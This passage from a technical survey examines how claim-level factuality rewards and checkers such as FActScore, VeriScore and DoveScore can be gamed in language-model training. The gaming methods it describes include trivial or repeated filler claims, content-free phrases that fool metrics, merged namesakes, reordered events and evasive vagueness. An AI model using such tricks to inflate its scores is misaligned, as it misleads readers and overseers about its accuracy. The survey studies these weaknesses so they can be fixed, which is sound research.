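For uncertain facts the penalty is much weaker. Suppose the starting model declines to answer one such prompt in a million. A policy that always declined would incur a penalty of β × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8β. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β at 0.001 for one model and 0.003 for another, which makes the penalty 0.014 or 0.041. Replacing the ten facts with a refusal would gain 0.40, which is more than either penalty, so in the long run the formula favours refusing. Actual training can turn out differently, because GRPO can't reinforce a refusal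 that the policy never samples, and because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. Even so, their model drifted into short, uninformative answers when β was too low.

Their verifier checks only whether the retrieved documents contradict the answer, so a false claim that the documents don't mention isn't penalized. Each p in the product is then the chance that a claim isn't contradicted, which is higher than the chance that it's true. The reward therefore allows more detail, including false detail.

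### Criteria that count only what is present

Rubrics encourage padding even more directly. If the grader applies a presence-based criterion correctly, adding text can turn it from unmet to met but not the reverse. Under a rubric made up only of such criteria, extra text never lowers the score, so the threshold for including something is zero.

The answer about the kitchen burn scored 0.67 and omitted the danger signs, an item with weight 1.0 out of 3.9. If the policy appends a list of ten complications that has a one-in-five chance of satisfying that item, the expected gain is 0.2 × 1.0/3.9 ≈ 0.05, and the nine irrelevant complications don't lower the score. The pitfall item does penalize some additions, since recommending butter would lose 0.9/3.9 ≈ 0.23. But it covers only butter and ice, so recommending toothpaste would not be penalized.

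A grader can instead distinguish an omission from an error. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) does this in GAMUT, a benchmark of factual completeness. An answer gets 1 for meeting a check, 0.5 for partly meeting it, 0 for missing it and −2 for contradicting it, and each contradiction also counts as two checks in the denominator. An answer that meets 6 of 10 equally weighted checks and misses the rest scores 0.6. If it also attempts a seventh, it scores 0.7 if the attempt is right and (6 − 2)/11 ≈ 0.36 if the attempt contradicts the check, so attempting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds about 0.70. True filler still doesn't lower the score, because it contradicts no check.

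## Tests that fool the claim checkers without any training

Filler should raise factual precision, going by the arithmetic. Testing whether it also fools a working claim checker doesn't require a policy. An experimenter can make a text worse in a known way and compare the scores of the two versions.

Such a test can show that the worse text would get a higher reward if the policy ever wrote it. Training won't necessarily lead the policy to exploit this weakness, because the policy may never write such a text.

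### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested two tricks. The first is to state what is true of almost anybody, for instance that the person exists, has a name and can breathe. The second is to repeat one safe fact in different words, for instance that a footballer plays football, is a professional footballer and has a career in football. They prompted Mistral-7B-Instruct to write texts of both kinds, then fine-tuned that model and the much weaker GPT-2 to write the same way when asked for an ordinary biography. Both models learned the tricks by imitation, without any reward.

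The table gives the factual precision of the results, with and without Core, the filter that Jiang and colleagues propose as a remedy.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
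| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

On FActScore, GPT-2's empty biographies scored 28 percentage points higher than Mistral's real ones. Repeating a fact worked badly for GPT-2, probably because this requires at least one true fact.

Jiang and colleagues also damaged ordinary biographies by falsifying each supported claim with 50% probability. They then merged the claims back into a text and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough added sentences, the damaged biographies scored higher than the undamaged ones on plain FActScore, but they never did with Core.

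Core works between extraction and checking, where it decides which claims count. An entailment model, which estimates whether one statement follows from another, first tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from. It then compares the claims with each other, and if one follows from another, Core may keep only one of the two. Each claim c also gets a weight,

w(c) = min over h of −log P(c | h),

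where h runs over a short list of statements that hold for nearly everyone in a biography, such as "Voss is a person" and "Voss breathes". A second model estimates the probability P. The more surprising a claim is, given those statements, the more it weighs. Finally, an optimizer picks the permitted set of claims with the largest total weight, provided that a minimum share of them follow from the text, and sends only that set to be checked.

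Suppose the extractor returns five claims about Clara Voss, with these invented probabilities:

| Claim | P | Weight | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss was a person | 1.0 | 0 | no |
| Voss was a botanist | 0.02 | 3.9 | no |
| Voss worked in botany | 0.02 | 3.9 | no |
| Voss was a Swiss botanist | 0.001 | 6.9 | yes |
| Voss was born in Bern | 0.005 | 5.3 | yes |

Core subtracts a small amount from every weight, which puts the first claim's weight below zero, so Core drops that claim. "Voss was a Swiss botanist" implies the other two claims about botany, and those two imply each other, so Core can keep only one of the three and keeps the one with the highest weight. If the birthplace is wrong and the rest is right, ordinary precision is 4/5 = 0.8, while precision with Core is 1/2 = 0.5.

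The weights also help against a model that lists alternatives because it doesn't know the answer. The claim that a coin landed both heads and tails can be split into two claims, one of them true, which gives a precision of 0.5. If the combined claim is less probable than the product of its parts' probabilities, Core keeps it instead of its parts, and the score is 0 because the combined claim is false.

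The Core filter lowered the precision of Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions from 83.4% to 71.3%. Its list of obvious statements covers what is true of any person, so a true but irrelevant remark about the bridges of Bern could pass. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding a relevance judgment for such cases. Like ordinary precision, precision with Core favours an answer that makes only one safe claim, as long as the claim is informative.

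### Phrases with no factual content

In the last step of the pipeline, a model judges whether the evidence supports a claim. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested models that make a similar judgment by scoring a summary against its source document. They looked for word pairs characteristic of the highest-scoring fifth of summaries and built the fragment "the document discusses" from them. A second phrase asserted that the summary agreed with the document.

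Submitted alone, in place of a summary, these phrases scored on average over 0.2 higher than the real summaries on four metrics: SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appended to a summary, they added 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as when people corrected the summary's factual errors. Individual cases could be far worse, as these examples, which Ramprasad and Wallace picked for effect, show:

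| Metric | Summary | Score | With phrase added | Phrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding helps confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| AlignScore | PlayStation 4 release date in the UK | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| MiniCheck | Water has "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 | 0.98 |

GPT-4o-mini, prompted to give a score, hardly reacted to the phrases, but it sometimes relied on its own knowledge when the source contradicted it. Given Wikipedia articles with altered facts, it rated a summary that was true in the real world above one that matched the article in 3.1% of cases. With genuine articles, it made the opposite mistake in 0.2% of cases. In training, such a checker could reward a policy for repeating the checker's own factual errors.

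The phrases are probably less likely to fool a full claim checker than to fool these metrics. A fragment like "the document discusses" contains no verifiable claim for VeriScore to extract. A policy is also unlikely to end a biography that way, so GRPO would rarely have such an ending to reinforce. Filler is much more likely to appear in the policy's samples, because ordinary answers already contain some.

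### True claims that mislead together

A text can also be false even when every claim in it is supported. It then gets the same reward as an accurate text with the same claims.

One way to produce such a text is to mix up people who share a name. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models retrieved passages about these people and asked for a biography. Llama-13b-chat wrote of a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with an American football figure's death year. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%.

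Their corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matches each group to one Wikipedia page, and checks the group against that page only. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models, and an automatic version then scored the same texts:

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | D-FActScore, automatic |
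|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |

Nobody had asked these models to mislead. They date from 2023, and current models may separate namesakes better, but the comparison between Llama and Tulu is relevant to any claim-by-claim reward. Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which gave it the higher FActScore, but it also mixed up more people. A policy that runs out of facts about one Clara Voss could likewise increase its reward by adding facts about another, and a checker that searches separately for each claim might mark them all as supported.

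Changing the order of events is another way to mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. In their opening example, Mike is violent, the couple breaks up, and Amy later goes out with John. If the outing is told first, it seems to have provoked the violence. To make such texts, GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini retold the story in the new order, presenting each event as happening after the one before. Annotators read 200 of these texts and judged that the meaning had changed in at least 96% of them at every level of difficulty.

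Zheng and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that an evaluator scores a randomly chosen accurate summary above a randomly chosen false one. An evaluator that guesses at random would have an AUC of 50%.

| Evaluator | Reads | AUC, average | AUC, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | single claims | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore | single sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
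| Qwen3-32B | whole text | 63.5% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | claims and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Decomposition does harm here, since the same model scored 14 points higher when it read the whole text than when it checked claims one by one. Newer and larger models may well beat 64% on whole texts, but a stronger model wouldn't fix FActScore, because splitting the text into claims removes the order of events before checking begins, unless a claim mentions it.

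DoveScore, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, separates events from descriptions and checks both. It then sorts the correct events twice, by their order in the source and by their order in the text, and lowers the score for each pair that comes out reversed. The formula is

α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D,

where S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, S_EO is the share of event pairs in the right order, and α is the share of claims that are events. Take a life of Voss with four events and two descriptions, all true, in which two of the six possible pairs of events are reversed. Its score is 4/6 × 1 × 4/6 + 2/6 × 1 ≈ 0.78, whereas its factual precision is 1. On the benchmark, all this extra work brought DoveScore only one point above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and at the hardest level it did slightly worse.

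### How finely the text is split

Suppose a two-sentence biography first calls Voss a Swiss botanist born in Bern in 1861, then credits her with a catalogue of alpine mosses. Only the birthplace is wrong. Precision is 1/2 if each sentence counts as one claim, but 4/5 if the first sentence is split into four claims.

Such differences can disappear in an average. When Jiang and colleagues replaced FActScore's splitting instructions with ones that produce smaller claims, the precision of Mistral's ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0% to 53.9%. Verdicts on individual claims can be much less stable. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged and split human-annotated facts into claims of different sizes, then had three small models check them. They measured a model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true"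 and "false". With retrieved passages as evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was most confident when each claim held one fact, and an older 7-billion-parameter Llama when each held two. A fine-tuned T5 model peaked at four facts, though its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across sizes.

How a claim was split also affected how often the verdict was right. The same Llama 3 model checked the pieces against retrieved passages each time, but accuracy on two-fact claims from Perplexity AI ranged from 0.23 to 0.75 across splitting methods. This may be partly because Lu and colleagues counted a claim as true only if every piece passed. If a checker wrongly rejects one true fact in ten, a true claim split into two pieces passes 81% of the time, but one split into eight passes only 43% of the time.

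Lu and colleagues' method, dynamic decomposition, trains a small network to decide whether to split each claim further, and rewards it when the checker's confidence rises. This method achieved the 0.75. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, however, it produced the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy of the five methods in all three checking set-ups. With retrieved passages, its accuracy was 0.65, while the others scored between 0.81 and 0.89. The others' lead may be partly misleading, because in one set-up all four scored exactly 0.835, which is what they would get by rejecting every claim if 83.5% of the claims were false. No policy was being trained here, but the splitter was, and its reward did not track accuracy on these claims.

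### When the central fact is wrong

When all claims are weighted equally, an error in the most important one can have little effect on a long answer's score. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then remove or falsify the most important information in each answer. For example, an answer about how many planets orbit the sun might omit the number eight, or say nine instead, and keep its other details.

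Their remedy, VITAL, has GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important to the question, regardless of whether it is true, and computes precision over the vital claims alone. For questions with a single answer, the results were:

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
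| Answers with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

The drops are about as large as arithmetic predicts. The original answers contained about 22 claims each, so one new error should lower the score by about 4.5 percentage points. Only about four of those claims were vital, so one error among them should lower the score for vital claims by about 23 points. The measure in the last row of the table is the most sensitive to a falsified answer, but it also flags 45% of the original answers, some of which may contain real errors.

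None of the three measures penalizes an answer for omitting the key fact. Wanner and colleagues detected the omission using a list of vital points drawn from source documents. Coverage of those points fell from 52.4% to 27.5% when the answer left out the key fact.

That worked much less well for open-ended requests such as biographies, where it is unclear which facts are vital. For these requests, 87.2% of the original answers already lacked at least one vital point, and removing the most important information raised the figure only to 91.2%.

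## Vague, ambiguous and unverifiable claims

A model that is unsure of a key fact can omit it, state it and risk being wrong, or state it so loosely that no evidence could refute it.

Vague and ambiguous claims can be hard to classify as either false or uncheckable. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), whose *AFaCTA* system finds checkable claims in political speeches, call a statement verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a search for evidence. By that test, "MIT is a good university" is less verifiable than a claim about MIT's place in a named ranking. People also find the boundary hard to draw. Two experts labelled sentences from speeches with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and they disagreed mostly over sentences whose verifiability was ambiguous.

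Specific claims can also be uncheckable, because no page settles them or the search misses the page that does. Song and colleagues' annotators left claims undecided for two reasons. Some claims were too general, such as one about a 2019 review of nicotine research that didn't identify the review. For others, the search results didn't mention part of the claim or didn't confirm how its parts were connected.

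### Four ways to treat what can't be checked

FActScore and SAFE extract claims even when they can't be checked, and FActScore counts those claims as unsupported. Song and colleagues found claims such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" in SAFE's output. Websites won't confirm a claim like that, so a harmless personal remark can lower the score as much as an invented date.

VeriScore's extractor skips advice, opinion and fiction. In GPT-4's answers, it found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories. But an extracted claim still counts against the answer if the search results neither support nor contradict it, so vagueness avoids a penalty only if it keeps the claim from being extracted.

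A third label is the solution of Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Their checker first sets aside questions, instructions and disclaimers. It then labels each remaining statement as supported, unsupported or undecidable. With U unsupported and D undecidable statements among V that it checks, the hallucination score is

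H = (U + 0.5 × D) / √V,

and lower is better. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues use H to select difficult prompts, but a developer could turn it into a reward by reversing its sign. They also report that Llama 3.1 405B was no more precise than the much smaller 70B version, which they attribute to the larger model's more subjective answers, since these earned more "undecidable" labels.

The fourth treatment penalizes only contradictions, as the all-or-nothing reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does.

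| Treatment of unverifiable claims | Used by | Incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported | FActScore | Punishes legitimate opinion and advice |
| Leave them out | VeriScore, at extraction | Makes vagueness free if the extractor skips it |
| Count them as half an error | FactBench | Makes vagueness cheaper than a likely error |
| Penalize only contradictions | All-or-nothing reward | Makes any claim safe if the evidence doesn't address it, including an invented one |

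To compare the treatments in numbers, take an answer about Ida Brenner, an invented engineer. It contains ten extracted claims, of which the evidence supports eight and leaves two undecided. The policy can add one more statement:

- "Born on 12 March 1961" has a 0.4 chance of being true.
- "Born in the early 1960s" has a 0.9 chance.
- "Widely respected" is something that no source confirms or denies, and VeriScore never extracts it.

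If a birth date is wrong, suppose that the evidence contradicts it. The expected scores are then:

| Added statement | FActScore precision | VeriScore precision | FactBench H (lower is better) | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.316 | 1.0 |
| Born on 12 March 1961 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.482 | 0.4 |
| Born in the early 1960s | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.332 | 0.9 |
| Widely respected | 0.727 | 0.800 | 0.452 | 1.0 |

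The loose date scores better than the exact date in every column. "Widely respected" also scores better than the exact date in every column except FActScore. This holds even under FactBench, which counts an undecidable remark as 0.5 of an error, because an exact date with a 0.4 chance of being true adds an expected 0.6 errors.

Preferring the loose date is sensible here, since the exact one is probably wrong. But the preference persists even when the exact date is very likely to be right. If the exact date had a 0.95 chance of being true and the loose date 0.99, adding the exact date would give an expected precision of 0.814 and adding the loose one 0.817. Each counts as one claim, so the exact date earns no extra credit for being more informative. The Core filter wouldn't change this, because it removes claims that are true of nearly everyone, and most people weren't born in the early 1960s.

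A developer could give specific claims extra weight. Suppose a supported decade earns 1 point, a supported exact date earns w points, and errors carry no penalty. For the well-known date, the exact answer has the higher expected reward if 0.95w > 0.99, so w must exceed only about 1.04. For the doubtful date, w would have to exceed 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. A weight of 1.5 would therefore encourage the policy to give the exact date when it is likely to be correct and the decade otherwise.

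The reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues has no such weight. Its detail term counts supported claims, so a correct decade counts as much as a correct exact date. Its relevance term could favour the exact date, because a judge may prefer a more informative answer. However, the judge is told not to verify facts, so a precise but invented date could also win the comparison, and the claim checker would then have to catch the error.

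### Honest and evasive hedging

Honest hedging shows how sure the model is and about what, as in "I think Brenner was born in 1961, but I'm not certain of the year". Evasive hedging only makes a claim harder to fault. The wording alone doesn't always distinguish the two. "Born in the early 1960s" is honest if the model knows no more than that, but evasive if it knows the date and leaves it out because the vaguer claim scores better.

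*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) treats a claim as a commitment to a set of possible situations. An exact date allows few situations, a decade allows more, and a refusal allows them all. The method asks a model the same question many times and groups the answers by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits the whole set. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because nearby years are easier to describe together. The method uses a separate set of questions with known answers to determine how vague the claims must be to keep errors below a chosen rate.

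Jiang, Liu and Van Durme report that, with this method, a 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a difficult question-answering dataset. Their accuracy measure deliberately doesn't penalize general answers, so the model could score higher by being less specific. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which also adjusts how specific each claim is, warns that such methods could make weak systems look trustworthy just because their claims are vague. It recommends reporting both precision and how much specificity remains.

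Checkers differ in how they handle hedging words. Under FactBench's instructions, the claim that gold "could" be more viable in consumer electronics if its price drops is verifiable, because it implies a measurable trend. The claim that it is "possible" for some obese people to be healthy is not verifiable, because "healthy" is undefined. A word like "may" or "could" doesn't by itself exclude a claim from checking, but it makes the claim harder to contradict with evidence.

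Some earlier claim-detection datasets excluded every opinion, so putting "I believe" in front of "hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" would have exempted it from checking. Ni and colleagues object that a false claim can do harm with or without those words, and they count a statement as factual if it explicitly contains a verifiable fact. "Some sources say" raises a different problem, because "Some sources say Brenner was born in 1961" is literally true if any website gives that year. A checker that keeps the opening words could therefore mark the claim as supported even if the year is wrong. Removing them would make it check the year itself.

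It can also be unclear what a claim refers to. FactBench's instructions rule out "the war" if the claim doesn't say which war. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues point out that VeriScore's fixed window of neighbouring sentences can miss context from further away, and their own pipeline uses the whole answer. Neither approach determines which person is meant when two people share a name, which is the problem D-FActScore addresses.

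### Training models to express uncertainty

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to express uncertainty in long answers. They ran FActScore on a model's answers and had GPT-4o rewrite some of the refuted claims as admissions of ignorance, such as "I am not sure when she was born". They first trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. For the second stage, they made bad examples by hedging supported claims and leaving false ones unhedged. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer well-hedged answers to the originals, and the originals to the badly hedged ones. DPO without the first stage didn't teach the model to express uncertainty effectively.

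Their measure of factual accuracy leaves hedged claims out altogether:

accuracy = supported / (supported + refuted).

If an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, hedging the two false ones raises its accuracy from 0.8 to 1. Hedging six of the true ones as well still gives 1, but the reader learns only two facts. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the share of hedges that are warranted. They turn each hedged claim into a short question, and the hedge counts as warranted if the model gets the question wrong. Broad hedges, such as being unsure about somebody's "early life", don't count. The answer with eight hedges would score at most 2/8 = 0.25 on this measure if the model can answer the questions about the six true claims.

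The results for biographies were:

| Model | Accuracy | Incorrect claims per answer | Warranted hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 38.8% | 27.9 | – |
| Mistral-7B, both stages | 65.4% | 6.5 | 80.7% |
| Llama3-8B, original | 51.9% | 20.4 | – |
| Llama3-8B, both stages | 71.4% | 4.8 | 70.9% |

Most of the hedges on biographies were warranted, but only 47.5% of Llama's hedges on LongFact were. Yang and colleagues say the answers remained comprehensive, although their averages suggest a considerable loss. If Llama's figures describe a typical answer, the number of supported claims fell from about 22 to about 12. This estimate is rough because averages of ratios don't convert exactly into counts.

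In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang's (2026) model reasons about a question and then lists its claims, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. Another prompt turns the claims above 0.8 into an answer that shows their confidences. The training examples came from answers that VeriScore had checked. A language model revised the confidences to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for undecided ones and near 0 for contradicted ones, so undecided claims were no longer treated as false.

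After further training on the confidences, the model received a claim-level reward. Each supported claim earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points and every other claim loses 0.6, so listing a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported exceeds 0.6. The exact date for Brenner would earn −0.2 on average and the decade +0.3. "Widely respected" would lose 0.6 if the model listed it, because the listed claims go straight to the checker, with no extractor to skip them. If too few of the listed claims are verifiable, the whole output gets −1. This closes VeriScore's loophole for unverifiable remarks, but a supported exact date still earns no more than a supported decade.

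Accuracy on biographies rose from 45.7% for the original Llama-3.1-8B to 65.9% for the new model. Liu and Wang quote 47.1% for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. That figure isn't fully comparable with the 65.9%, because VeriScore had to extract claims from the other models' prose, whereas it checked the new model's lists directly.

#### Why a reward for calibration failed

Confidences are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims with confidence 0.7 are true. Liu and Wang first tried to reward calibration and accuracy together. With z = 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, p as the stated confidence and ε as the fixed cost per claim, they summed this over all claims:

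z + [1 − (z − p)²] − ε.

The bracketed term gives the highest average reward when the stated confidence matches the claim's chance of being true. For a claim with a 0.4 chance of being true, a stated confidence of 0.4 earns 0.76 on average and a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.51. Yet about 95% of the confidences ended up above 0.9. As training made more of the claims correct, high confidence became the right choice for most of them. GRPO also gives each output one overall reward, and differences in which claims were correct affected that reward much more than differences in how well the confidences matched the claims' accuracy.

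DPO worked better, because each pair contained the same claims with different confidences. Liu and Wang measured calibration mainly by the chance that a correct claim gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one. On FactBench, this was 0.62 with the best joint reward, 0.65 after DPO and 0.67 after the final stage. Guessing would give 0.5, and even the best version often gives an incorrect claim a higher confidence than a correct one.

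#### Softening doubtful content

Luo and colleagues use reliability labels for whole reasoning steps instead of a confidence for each claim. In the training data, the share of a step's claims that VeriScore marks as supported determines the step's label. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the result. Smaller models then learn further from the token probabilities of a larger trained model.

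The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 over five benchmarks from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with 68.0 after reinforcement learning on a VeriScore reward. The method also shortened the final answers of three Qwen3 models by 56% to 63%, and their reasoning by at most 13%. Separately, Luo and colleagues flipped reliability labels at random. Answers grew longer when unreliable steps were labeled reliable and shorter when reliable steps were labeled unreliable, so the labels influence what the model says.

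The shorter answers kept enough supported claims to score well on F1, but F1 doesn't measure whether those claims became less specific. The labels may also teach the model to drop true but obscure facts that VeriScore's search can't confirm.

### Whether training makes claims vaguer

No published study appears to have measured how specific a model's claims are before and after training on a claim-level reward. The idea that such training makes models vaguer is so far an inference from the reward formulas.

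In the closest check, Liu and Wang found that an early stage of training, which rewarded verifiable, relevant and faithful claims, made the claims more verifiable. But the judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which had also supplied the reward, and the result describes the model before the factuality reward was introduced. The check also measured verifiability rather than vagueness, and a vague claim such as "born in the early 1960s" can still be verifiable.

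Liu and Wang's training examples do include deliberately loosened claims. In one demonstration that the model imitated, an account of the Haymarket Riot, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before has a confidence of 0.4, and the same claim with "several" instead of "two" has 0.95. The final answer says "several". Another demonstration, about cave art, replaces "oldest" with "famous" because "oldest" is hard to verify. Unlike the change to "several", which keeps a checkable fact, this change replaces a checkable fact with praise.

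*Factuality on Demand* (2026) trains models to drop their least certain details when a user asks for greater accuracy. It measures informativeness by the number of facts mentioned, which wouldn't show whether a model had replaced a precise claim with a vaguer one. For example, a birth decade and a birth date would each count as one fact.

The short questions in *LoGU* suggest a better test. An experimenter could ask the model for Brenner's date of birth before and after training and compare its replies with what it writes in her biography. If the trained model still gives the correct date when asked but writes "the early 1960s" in the biography, its writing has become vaguer even though it is no less certain of the date.

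## Published training experiments with claim-level rewards

In the first experiments with claim-level rewards, researchers trained models offline, on answers they had ranked or labelled in advance, because claim checkers were still too slow for online training.

### Rankings made in advance

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write short biographies and answer medical questions. For each of 288 people, they sampled ten biographies, scored each one's factual precision with FActScore, and paired every biography with every other, which gave up to 45 pairs per person. They used the higher-scoring biography in each pair as the preferred answer for DPO.

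The experiments also tested a score that needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim in a biography into a question, such as when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. If 14 of the answers are 1955 and six are 1953, the claim scores 0.7, the share of the most common answer. A claim that he was born in 1953 would also score 0.7, so this score favours topics on which the model's answers agree, whether or not the biography's claims are correct.

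These are the results for Llama 2, with average counts per answer:

| Model | Biographies: correct / incorrect facts | Precision | Medical: correct / incorrect facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Imitation only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| DPO, ranked by FActScore | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |

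Llama-2-Chat is Meta's chatbot version of Llama 2. DPO started from the imitation-only model, which had learned to copy the sampled answers, good and bad. Tian and colleagues report that ranking by FActScore cut the error rate by 53% for biographies and 50% for medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat. The table's figures for medical questions match this, but its error rates for biographies, 22.6% for Llama-2-Chat and 12.0% with FActScore ranking, give a cut of 47%.

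The biographies had about two fewer correct facts than Llama-2-Chat's and almost six more than the imitation-only model's, so whether training reduced detail depends on the baseline. Writing quality declined more clearly. GPT-4 judged the FActScore-trained model more fluent than the imitation-only one in only 33% of 100 samples, and Tian and colleagues describe its answers as somewhat terser. In their sample biography of the filmmaker Greta Gerwig, the imitation-only model dates her interest in film to 2002, when she supposedly attended an art institute in San Francisco. The trained model writes that she "started acting at a young age" and names the same two films twice. This is only one sample, but rewarding precision does not penalize vagueness or repetition.

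Biographies are an easy case, since a good one consists almost entirely of facts. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a wide mix of requests. They had the model separate requests that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For each factual request, they sampled four answers and paired the one with the highest share of correct facts with the one with the lowest. They dropped the pair if the two answers differed too much in how well they followed the instructions. The model itself ranked a second set of pairs, which rewarded following instructions.

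| Training | Win rate | Biography precision | Correct / wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Instruction pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Factual pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Both, after more factual imitation | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

The win rate is the share of 805 general requests on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer to that of the model trained on instruction pairs. Training on factual pairs alone brought the win rate to 40.8%, still well above the imitation-only model. The model was therefore no less helpful than before, but it was less helpful than ordinary preference training would have made it, and its biographies were 22% shorter than after ordinary preference training. Combining the two kinds of pairs recovered the win rate but lost some of the precision.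 None of these models matched the 53.1% that the original Llama 2 scored on biographies with five examples in its prompt and no further training.

Lin and colleagues also found that the preferred answers have to come from the model itself. In a pilot with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they let a copy of the model consult retrieved documents, which raised its precision on biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. When they used those biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers, precision after DPO fell to 23.5%. DPO on rankings of only the unaided biographies raised precision to 41.6%. They attribute the drop to the retrieved biographies containing facts unknown to the model, so that DPO taught it to state things it didn't know.

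*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) used F1@100 instead of precision and set the threshold for a desirable answer at 0.75. Its training method, which is related to DPO, also labels each sentence, and a sentence counts as desirable only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. The training signal therefore depends on where in the answer an error occurs. Huang and Chen ran three rounds of sampling, checking and training.

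| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | F1@100 | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, before | 66.8 | 77.4% | 61.7 | 4.41 |
| Gemma-2B, after | 135.1 | 79.6% | 86.5 | 5.70 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 121.5 | 71.9% | 80.0 | 7.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 132.6 | 78.5% | 87.3 | 7.44 |

The number of claims in Gemma's answers doubled, while their precision hardly changed. If the averages describe a typical answer, supported claims rose from about 52 to 108 and unsupported ones from about 15 to 28, so a reader of the "more factual" model would see almost twice as many errors. Llama's unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29. This difference is expected because F1@100 rewards extra claims only up to 100 supported ones. Llama already had about 87, so it had little to gain except through precision.

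When Huang and Chen left out general preference data and trained on factual labels alone, the model often repeated itself and its F1@100 ended at 61.3, slightly below where it started. A single round of sampling and training reached only 77.1, compared with 86.5 after three rounds. More passes over the same answers made the results worse, because the model had changed and the old answers no longer resembled what it wrote.

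### A claim checker inside the training loop

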